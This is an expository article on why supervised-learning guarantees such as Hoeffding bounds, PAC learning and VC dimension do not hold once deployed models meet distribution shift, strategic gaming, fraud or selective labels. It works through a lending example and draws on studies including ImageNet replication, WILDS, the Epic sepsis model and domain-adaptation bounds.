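# Distribution shift, gaming and feedback amplification in deployed learning systems, and why supervised learning guarantees do not cover them

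## What does a supervised learning guarantee promise?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a rule, or model, to examples. Each example pairs an input, such as the details on a loan application, with the correct answer, or label, such as whether the borrower repaid. The model then predicts the label for inputs whose outcome nobody knows yet. Spam filters, credit scores and many diagnostic tools work this way. Statistical learning theory, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, provides theorems about how often such a model will err on new cases. These theorems apply only when the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

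Deployed models often fail to meet that condition. The population changes. People who want a favourable decision alter what they report, and others look for the model's mistakes. The model's decisions also determine some of the data its owner later uses to test and retrain it. Seeing how each of these affects the theorems requires their exact statements and an example. The example here is a lender that trains a model on its past loans, uses it to predict whether a new applicant will repay, and approves or rejects the applicant based on the prediction.

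### Measured error and true error

The lender's training set consists of the loans whose outcome it already knows. Learning theory treats these loans as draws from a probability distribution D over pairs of application and outcome, called the training distribution. A model's risk is its expected loss on a stated distribution. If every mistake counts equally, the risk is the probability that the model errs on a fresh draw. The lender cannot compute the risk on D because D is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of errors on the cases it has. The learning algorithm picks a model from a hypothesis class, such as all scorecards that add up points for the same thirteen characteristics. A standard method is to pick the model with the lowest empirical risk on the training set.

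The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption links risk to empirical risk. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state it in *Understanding Machine Learning*, each training example is drawn from D independently of all the others.

Errors on the training set make a poor estimate of risk, because the algorithm chose the model for its success on exactly those cases. The usual remedy is to hold some cases back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. Suppose the lender sets aside n cases, drawn i.i.d. from D, and keeps them out of the training. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set:

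|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the chance of an unrepresentative test set that the lender is willing to accept. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3.69 and the denominator is 20,000, so the square root is 0.0136. A model that errs on 8% of the test cases therefore has a true error between about 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many test cases. The bound holds for a logistic regression, a neural network or an arbitrary rule, because it does not depend on how the model works.

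However, the lender must have chosen the model before looking at the test cases. If it tests a model, adjusts it and tests again on the same 10,000 cases, the adjusted model depends on those cases, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Had the lender fixed 1,000 models beforehand, the margin covering all of them at once would be only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows that when each new model depends on earlier results, the test set may have to grow in proportion to the number of models tried if the lender sees the exact error rates. Adding random noise to each reported error rate reduces this growth to roughly the square root of that number.

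### The PAC guarantee

Hold-out testing evaluates one finished model. A second kind of guarantee covers the learning procedure and specifies in advance how many examples are enough. Leslie Valiant introduced this criterion, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. A procedure PAC-learns a hypothesis class if, for every distribution D and any ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a model whose risk on D is at most ε when given enough i.i.d. examples from D. "Approximately" refers to ε, the tolerated error rate, and "probably" refers to δ, which again allows for an unrepresentative sample. The simplest version of the definition also assumes that some model in the class makes no errors.

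How many examples are enough was an open question for decades, though only by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with a procedure that trains many models on overlapping parts of the data and lets them vote. Up to constant factors, the necessary and sufficient number is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. "Up to constant factors" means that the formula describes how the requirement grows and does not tell a lender how many loans to collect. The lower bounds that Hanneke cites do carry constants. With d = 1,001 and with ε and δ both at 1%, no procedure can guarantee success on fewer than 3,125 examples.

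The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that approve everyone whose income exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1. One threshold approves a single applicant and another rejects them, but for two applicants with different incomes, no threshold approves the poorer and rejects the richer. Rules that approve incomes within an interval have dimension 2. Rules that approve everyone inside an axis-aligned rectangle, with income on one axis and debt on the other, have dimension 4. They cannot label five points in every possible way, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains any remaining point, and so cannot reject it.

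In these simple cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class built from a sine wave that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Such a class is not PAC learnable, because for any sample size it can fit every labelling of some set twice as large as the sample. If the learner sees labels for only half of that set, they carry no information about the labels of the other half.

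The assumption of an error-free model is false for lending, where two applicants with identical forms may turn out differently. The agnostic version drops this assumption and promises only a risk at most ε above that of the best model in the class. If the best possible scorecard errs on 20% of applicants, a lender that has chosen ε = 1% is promised an error rate of at most 21%. The agnostic version also needs more data. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) shows that the denominator of the sample-size bound changes from ε to ε², which is a factor of a hundred for ε = 1%. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that empirical risk minimisation reaches the best possible rate in the agnostic setting, but not always in the error-free one.

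### Where the proof uses its assumptions

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a short proof of the guarantee for a finite class of N models, one of which makes no errors. Here a model is bad if its risk on D exceeds ε. The learner returns a model that fits all m training examples, so it can fail only if some bad model fits all of them.

A bad model gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad models, so the probability that any of them gets all m examples right is at most N·e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives ln(N/δ)/ε examples. For a million candidate models, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, 1,682 loans suffice. A billion models would require 2,372. For infinite classes, the VC dimension serves a similar purpose by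 limiting how many different labellings the class can produce on a given sample.

The figure 1 − ε depends on there being one distribution. "Bad" means bad on D, and the training examples come from D, so each example has a chance of at least ε to expose a bad model. If the lender cares about applicants from a different deployment distribution, a model can fit every training example without any luck and still be wrong about most of those applicants. More data from D will not help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same and every label flips. No learner can tell from unlabelled inputs alone whether the labels have flipped, so no guarantee about deployment can be proved without some assumption that links the two distributions.

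Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the draws are independent. If the lender's 1,682 records were all copies of a single loan, a bad model would fit them all with a probability of up to 99%, compared with about one in 22 million for independent loans. Real records are less extreme, but loans to the employees of one factory may all fail in the month it closes, so they contain less information than the same number of independent loans.

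Adding up over all N models implicitly assumes that D stays the same whichever model the lender picks. If each model instead attracts its own population of applicants once in use, each model is applied to a different distribution, and the training sample may come from none of them. Theorists describe this dependence with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The classical theorem assumes that this map is constant.

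PAC learning guarantees hold for every distribution D, and this generality is a large part of their appeal. But the definition uses the same D both to generate the examples and to measure the risk, so the guarantees do not cover a predictor trained on one distribution and used on another.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the hold-out and PAC bounds limit only the average error and give no assurance about any particular applicant. A model with a true error of 1% may make its mistakes at random across all applicants, or it may misjudge every applicant from a group that makes up 1% of the population and nobody else. The 95% is the probability that the lender drew a representative sample, not the probability that the model judges a given applicant correctly.

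### Who chooses the lender's data

The theorems assume that cases arrive at random and that nobody chooses them. The syllabus of a seminar at the Technion lists four reasons why this assumption fails in practice, all of which a lender can expect to face: natural drift, strategic behaviour by users, adversarial manipulation, and shifts that the model itself causes.

Drift can occur when the lender has trained its model on loans from years of growth and then a recession begins, or it opens branches in another region. The assumption of a single distribution fails because conditions have changed, although applicants may still arrive independently and without trying to influence the model. If only the mix of applicants changes, and applicants with the same details on their forms repay as often as before, this is a covariate shift, and there are ways to correct for it. A recession probably also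 changes how likely those applicants are to repay.

Loan applicants do have a stake in the lender's decision. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender whose model finds that people in Oxford shoes repay and people in sneakers default. Once the lender takes footwear into account, all applicants soon arrive in Oxfords, but none of them is more creditworthy than before. This is gaming, in which people change their recorded features to get a better decision without changing the quality that the model is meant to predict. It violates the assumption that D stays the same whichever model the lender deploys. The correlation was real in the training data, and a hold-out test would have confirmed it, but the lender destroyed it by acting on it. Gaming can also do more harm than reducing accuracy. Filmus and colleagues, whose applications include loan approval, construct a class of VC dimension 1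 that becomes unlearnable once people can shift their features by a small fixed distance.

Unlike an ordinary applicant, a fraudster wants the model to err. He submits an application, notes the answer, changes the stated employer or the amount, and tries again until something passes. Then he repeats what worked. His applications are not independent, because each depends on the response to the one before. Nor do they come from a single fixed distribution, because he chooses inputs where the model errs. A model with a 1% error rate would still err on every application in a stream that exploits one known mistake. The lender would need a bound on the worst case among the inputs a fraudster can produce, and a guarantee about average error does not provide one.

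The remaining breach requires no change in anyone's behaviour. Repayment data exist only for loans that somebody approved, a problem called selective labels. The lender's past decisions, and from now on its model's decisions, determine which cases enter the training and test sets, so these cases do not come from the distribution of applicants. Selective labels are also common well outside lending. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released him.

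The gap can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American lending platform. They cover 390,644 applications, of which 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. The platform made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with a credit score below 660 or to the 23,097 without a usable score, so there are no loan outcomes to learn from for these two groups, which make up more than half of all applicants. The recorded amounts are also not directly comparable, because a rejected application shows the amount requested, while an issued loan may show the amount left after the credit department reduced it.

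A hold-out test does not reveal any of this. If the lender tests its model on 10,000 completed loans, Hoeffding's inequality applies and the margin of 1.4 points is correct for approved applicants, but the lender wants to know about all applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated a credit model's accuracy on the full applicant population.

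Banks have long used statistical methods called reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such analysis, of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. These records alone are compatible with any default rate among all applicants from 1.7% (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 60.8% (if none would have). A method that gives a single figure must therefore rely on an assumption, and the paper concludes that the data do not identify the quantity the correction is meant to supply.

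Retraining may not help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a range of models accept only one type of applicant, and those applicants always have good outcomes. A lender that deployed any of these models and looked only at the applicants it accepted would find nothing to correct.

### Trained models as software parts

Léon Bottou, then at Facebook AI Research, described what this means for engineering in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a talk at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning. Bottou (2015) argued that engineers build large systems by relying on specifications. A car designer does not design the alloy of each screw, and a programmer can call a sorting routine without reading its code, because the routine fulfils a contract to sort whatever data it receives, however strange.

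Bottou calls the guarantee that comes with a trained model a weak contract. His example is a hypothetical product that detects 1,000 categories of object with an error rate below 1%. That rate is measured on a particular test set and is no longer guaranteed if the distribution of images changes. A sorting routine still sorts data when a programmer puts it to a new use, but the object recogniser may receive images unlike those in the test set and output nonsense, which makes the program built around it fail. Bottou adds that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help.

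A program cannot tell from a single image whether it "comes from D", because that is not a property of the image itself. Similarly, no single application shows the lender that a recession has begun, and by the time defaults reveal it, the lender has already made the loans. Other parts also have a limited range of use, but an engineer can measure the temperature to see whether it exceeds a steel screw's maximum, and a sorting routine can check each list it receives.

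Bottou argues that writing a better specification is not an option either, because people use learning for the tasks they cannot specify. A programmer can prove that an algorithm correctly detects whether a drawn shape is one connected piece, because that property has a mathematical definition, but no such definition exists for looking like a mouse. A large set of examples takes the place of the specification, so the guarantee can hardly be stronger than the examples. Bottou did see some room for improvement in methods that aim to increase the number of inputs a system can answer reliably, rather than its average accuracy.

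Bottou made a related point about systems that keep learning while in use. Suppose one team at a website writes the code that selects recommendations, and shows a few at random to discover good ones. A second team writes the code that sets fonts, and trains it to emphasise what users like. The font code learns that the random recommendations are unpopular and prints them small, so they get even fewer clicks. The first team concludes from its experiments that there is little left to discover and that it can explore less. Both teams have followed good practice, but each module's training data depend on every other module. Bottou doubted that closer supervision could solve this, because it does not scale beyond a handful of teams. In a lending company, the marketing department influences who applies and the collections department influences who repays, so either can change the credit model's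 data without changing the model.

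## How much accuracy is lost when inputs change?

A lender's model can become less accurate even if neither the model nor any applicant's behaviour changes. Suppose it is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the lender then expands into a region where half the applicants are self-employed, the error rate there will be 16%.

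A lender that knew each group's error rate and the new mix of groups could have predicted the 16%. Usually nobody knows which groups matter, so researchers measure the loss of accuracy by testing models on data from a new source.

### Rebuilding a test set

Accuracy can fall a long way even when researchers try to keep the data source the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

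Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. A decade of tuning models on the same test images did not seem to explain the rest, because the newest models would then have lost the most. They tended to lose less than older models, and the ranking hardly changed.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the new images being slightly harder for people to recognise. Recht's team had tried to prevent this by matching the old and new images on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows the labelled object. But with only about ten annotators per image, some unclear images scored well by luck, and this happened more often among the new candidates because they came from an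 unfiltered pool. When 40 annotators judged each image afresh, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

### Losses across hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. The table shows six of its results. The measures differ between tasks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

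| Task | What changes | Measure | Comparison figure | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | Macro F1 (each species counts equally) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting wheat heads in field photos | Region | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Year | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
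| Completing program code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | From all comments to the worst-served demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |

How much of an accuracy gap is due to the shift depends on the comparison figure. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together, so a model might do badly in such a region even if it had trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore compared the wheat model with one trained on images from both the old and new regions, and tested both on the new regions. The 93.2% for tissue slides comes from the original hospitals, so that gap could arise partly or entirely because the new hospital's slides are harder.

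These ten datasets are also weak evidence of how often a shift is harmful, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large drops in accuracy. They left out datasets where the shift reduced accuracy only slightly, including object recognition for driving across locations and review classification over time. In New York police records of pedestrian stops, they found large differences in accuracy between racial groups and between locations, but they did not attribute these differences to distribution shift because training a model specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce them.

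Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. The methods helped only with toxic comments, where the best one raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56% to 70% by giving extra weight to the group on which the model does worst. On the tissue slides, none of the three beat ordinary training.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

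*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

This gap reflects a change in how sepsis was labeled as well as a change of patients. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team used a different definition.

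Later studies confirm the weak performance and show that it varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine sites. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on a hospital's mix of patients, much as it depends on the mix of applicants for the lender.

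Other Epic tools lost less. Patel and colleagues found that an index of patient deterioration scored 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests, and a readmission model scored 0.70, against 0.73. An end-of-life care index fell further, from 0.89 to 0.76. The loss ranged from almost nothing to a serious failure even among one supplier's products, and a hospital could not have predicted it from the supplier's figures alone.

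Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Each site had first adjusted the new model to its own past records. But Epic had also switched to a different type of model, so the comparison does not show how much the local data helped.

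Hospitals still differed in the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases, which was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases or send its staff far too many alerts. Even with a threshold set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis.

### Does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

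In Recht's experiment, the models lost accuracy but largely kept their ranking. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original distribution. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line on rescaled axes, a finding known as "accuracy on the line". Accuracy on the original distribution explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data for satellite images, and over 99% for several variants of CIFAR-10. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line.

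The lender's two groups show how such a line can arise. If every candidate model errs fifteen times as often on self-employed applicants as on salaried ones, each model's error after the expansion is three and a third times its error before. The model that is best on the old applicants is therefore also best on the new ones.

The rule fails if a model gets better at one group by getting worse at the other. Suppose a second model relies more heavily on regular monthly deposits, which are informative about employees but misleading about the self-employed. It errs on 0.5% of salaried and 35% of self-employed applicants. Its error rate is lower than the first model's on the old mix (3.95% against 4.8%) but higher on the new mix (17.75% against 16%). Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" for a pattern like this, which improves accuracy on the old data and reduces it on the new.

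Miller and colleagues themselves found one clear exception, in the tissue slides. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. If the new hospital had chosen among these models by their test accuracy, it could have picked one that did no better than chance on its own slides.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in several real datasets where the models that did better on old data did worse on new data. In such cases, selecting models by their accuracy on old data misses the ones that do best on new data, in studies as well as in practice. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that a spurious correlation combined with many wrong labels in the training data can cause this reversal. In its experiments on handwritten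 digits and satellite images, accuracy on new data rose with accuracy on old data when few labels were wrong, but fell when many were. In the satellite experiment, stopping training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels restored the usual positive relationship.

A more recent objection is that the linear relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data may result from averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets of the new data on which this relation does not hold. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the most accurate ones got wrong. The team separated out examples that were merely hard to classify.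 On the remaining subsets, which sometimes contained more than half of the test set, models with higher accuracy on old data had lower accuracy on new data.

Because the search looks for failures, the size of these subsets does not show how often a deployed model will meet such a population. The subsets do show that the line can slope upward for a whole benchmark while sloping downward for a large part of it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which Salaudeen co-wrote, argues that many benchmarks show the line because their new data contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. If so, accuracy on the line reflects which shifts researchers chose to test.

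### Do scale and pretraining help?

Many current models are pretrained, meaning they learn from a large, broad dataset before they learn from examples of the task. Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining depended on the task. On the satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as models trained from scratch, so at the same accuracy on old data, both kinds lost the same amount of accuracy on new data. On the camera-trap photos, the pretrained models followed a different line. On the tissue slides, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

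These models are small by today's standards, and the results do not show whether larger ones lose less accuracy or only make their mistakes on rarer cases. Average accuracy cannot show this either. If a larger model halves the lender's error on salaried applicants to 1% but leaves the error on other applicants at 30%, overall error falls from 4.8% to 3.9% on the old mix but only from 16% to 15.5% on the new one. To distinguish these possibilities, a study has to compare models of different sizes and report errors for rare groups separately. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

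### When the relation between input and label changes

In the two-group example, only the mix of inputs changed, but a recession may also change the relation between input and label. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to separate the two effects. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the training distribution P, and R_Q(x) its expected loss on the same input under the deployment distribution Q. The method compares them on a shared distribution S, made up of inputs that occur in both populations. The total loss of accuracy then has three parts:

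- the change in average R_P as the inputs move from P to S
- the average of R_Q − R_P over S
- the change in average R_Q as the inputs move from S to Q

The first and third parts measure the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of a changed relation. Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 50% while a recession raises the error rates to 4% for salaried applicants and 40% for self-employed applicants. The overall error rises from 4.8% to 22%, a loss of 17.2 points. If a fifth of the applicants in S are self-employed, the three parts are 2.8, 3.6 and 10.8 points, so the changed inputs account for 13.6 points and the changed relation for 3.6. The calculation requires some labelled cases from the new population, but fewer than training a new model would.

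The more common kind of change seems to depend on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that changed inputs are prevalent in image recognition, where people label different pictures consistently. It says that changed relations between inputs and labels are prevalent in tabular data, such as loan or patient records, because the tables leave out relevant variables.

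Omitting a variable from the lender's application form can have this effect. Suppose the form has no question about employment, and that among applicants with otherwise identical forms, 4% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed default. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 50%, the default rate for that form rises from 5.6% to 12%. If the form included employment, the same shift would appear as a change in inputs.

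*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that research had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, despite its wide use in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Koh and colleagues write that many shifts in medicine involve a changed relation between inputs and labels, for example after hospitals revise a clinical procedure or the definition of a diagnosis. Published benchmarks may therefore under-represent this kind of change, although this is a judgement about two fields and not a count of deployed systems.

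### What a monitor can see without labels

A lender sees each applicant's details immediately but may wait years to find out who repays. Many monitoring systems therefore compare new inputs with the training inputs and raise an alarm when they differ. For example, if the application form records employment and self-employed applicants become five times as common, a simple count will show the change.

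The comparison is less reliable for images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that most of the 40 detection methods tested on seven benchmarks were markedly worse at spotting a foreign object when it did not resemble the part of the image that the model relies on. In photographs of reddish skin lesions, for instance, one widely used method detected red ink marks much better than black ones.

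A model can also be accurate on inputs that trigger an alarm. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector flagged most of the radar images in one set as outliers, but the classifiers remained highly accurate on them. On another set, the classifier with the most flagged images was the most accurate of those tested.

Other methods try to estimate accuracy directly, for example from how often several models agree on the unlabelled cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many such methods and finds that they fail when the new data contain subgroups defined by strong spurious correlations. In a similar test without such correlations, the five methods did not fail in this way.

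A better detector could fix some of these problems, but it could not reveal a change that leaves the inputs as they were, as with the flipped labels described earlier. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, which have the same mean and a variance of 1. In the training data the outcome is a + αX₁ + βX₂ plus noise. After the shift the two features swap effects, so the outcome is a + βX₁ + αX₂ plus noise. The inputs, the model's predictions and the outcomes each have the same overall distribution as before, but the model's mean squared error grows by 2(α − β)².

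The paper's method distinguishes the two cases by comparing how much each feature contributes to the old model and to a model trained on the new data. But training the second model requires outcomes for the new borrowers, so the lender must wait to see which of them repay.

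## What can be proved when inputs change?

A lender that expands into a new region has old loans with known outcomes and new applications without outcomes. Domain adaptation is the task of using both samples to build a good model for the new population. As the earlier case of flipped labels showed, no method can guarantee success without assumptions about how the two populations differ. Theorists have therefore asked which assumptions are enough, and what a lender can still prove if it assumes very little.

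### Three kinds of shift

As before, P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Theorists classify shifts by what changes between P and Q and what stays the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | How often each input leads to each label | More applicants are self-employed, but people with the same form repay as often as before |
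| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs look like among cases with the same label | More borrowers default, but defaulters look like earlier defaulters and repayers like earlier repayers |
| Concept shift | How often an input leads to each label | Possibly the mix of inputs | In a recession, people with the same form default more often |

The names of these shifts vary between papers. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) calls label shift "target shift". *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses "label shift" for a change in the labelling rule, which is concept shift in the table.

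Label shift also changes the relation between input and label, but the lender can calculate the change. Suppose that 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers once missed a phone bill. If 10% of borrowers default, then 6% of all borrowers missed a bill and defaulted, and 9% missed a bill and repaid, so the default rate among those who missed a bill is 40%. If the overall default rate doubles to 20%, the two shares become 12% and 8%, and the default rate among those who missed a bill rises to 60%.

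Under label shift, the lender can infer the new default rate before any new loan falls due. The share of people who missed a bill rises from 15% to 20%, which under label shift can only happen if the default rate is now 20%. The same calculation gives a wrong answer if more people missed a bill because the phone company changed its payment dates. Under an unrestricted concept shift, the lender can't infer the new default rate this way, because it can learn the new relation between inputs and outcomes only from new outcomes.

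### Importance weighting

A covariate shift leaves the model's expected loss on each input unchanged, so the lender only has to correct for how often each input occurs. Importance weighting does this by counting each old loan w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) times, where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of old and new applicants with input x. In the weighted average, P(x) cancels:

Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · loss(x) = Σ Q(x) · loss(x)

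The right-hand side is the risk on Q. Once the lender has used the new applications to work out the weights, it can estimate this risk from old loans alone.

In the earlier example, 90% of the old applicants were salaried (group A) and 10% were self-employed (group B), while applicants in the new region are split evenly between the two. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 old loans and finds 18 errors among 900 salaried borrowers and 30 among 100 self-employed ones. The plain error rate is 4.8%. The weighted rate, which estimates the model's error rate in the new region, is (18 × 5/9 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 16%. The lender can also use these weights in training, so that the algorithm minimizes the weighted error.

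This estimate is noisier, however, because it depends mostly on the 100 self-employed borrowers. With 1,000 old loans, its standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,000 labelled loans from the new region. The lender would need about 5,400 old loans to match that precision.

Larger weights make this much worse. If only one old borrower in a thousand was self-employed, the weight would be 500. A sample of 1,000 loans would have a 37% chance of containing no self-employed borrowers, and the estimate would then be about 1%. If the sample contained one, the estimate would be about 1% if the model was right about that person and about 51% if it was wrong.

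If no old borrower was self-employed, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The old loans would contain no information about group B, so the model might be right about everyone in that group or about no one. The error rate in the new region could then be anything from 1% to 51%.

Extreme weights are common when data have many features. Suppose a loan application records ten independent yes-or-no characteristics, and the share of applicants with each one rises from 10% to 50%. An applicant with all ten was one in ten billion before the shift and is one in 1,024 after it, which gives a weight of almost ten million. In practice, the lender will never have seen such an applicant before the shift.

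### A bound that does not need overlap

Another approach is to bound how much worse a model can do on Q than on P. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every model in a hypothesis class satisfies

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The middle term, half the discrepancy d, compares the two input distributions. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of old applicants and some fraction of new ones, and ½ d is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of models. (d is defined as twice this gap.) If two of the lender's models disagree about every self-employed applicant and nobody else, they disagree on 10% of old applicants and 50% of new ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If only the mix of self-employed and other applicants has changed, no pair has a larger gap.

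The last term, λ, measures how well one model could serve both populations. It is the smallest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h be the lender's model and h* the model that achieves the smallest sum.

1. On new applicants, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. The error of h on Q is therefore at most the error of h* on Q plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
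2. By the definition of the discrepancy, they disagree on Q at most ½ d more often than on P.
3. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on P is therefore at most the sum of their errors on P.

The bound is the sum of these terms. If the best joint model is wrong on 1% of old applicants and 3% of new ones, λ is 4%, and the bound for the lender's model is 4.8% + 40% + 4% = 48.8%. The model's actual error rate on new applicants is 16%. The bound can be far too high for the lender's model because the discrepancy is calculated for the worst possible pair of models.

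Unlike importance weighting, the bound can be useful even if no input occurs in both populations, because the discrepancy ignores differences that don't affect how often any two models in the class disagree. The lender can also estimate the discrepancy without labels. It marks each application as "old" or "new" and looks for the rule that best separates the two groups. Each candidate rule classifies applications by whether two of the lender's models disagree on them. The gap is 1 minus the sum of the best rule's error rates on the two groups. The rule "self-employed means new" is wrong about 10% of the old applicants and 50% of the new ones, which again gives 40 points.

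A guarantee on the estimate requires a great deal of data. For linear scorecards with thirteen characteristics, whose VC dimension is 14, the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds a margin of 67 percentage points when the lender has 10,000 applications from each population. With a million from each, the margin is still 8 points. Finding the best separating rule is also computationally intractable for most useful classes, so practitioners use approximations.

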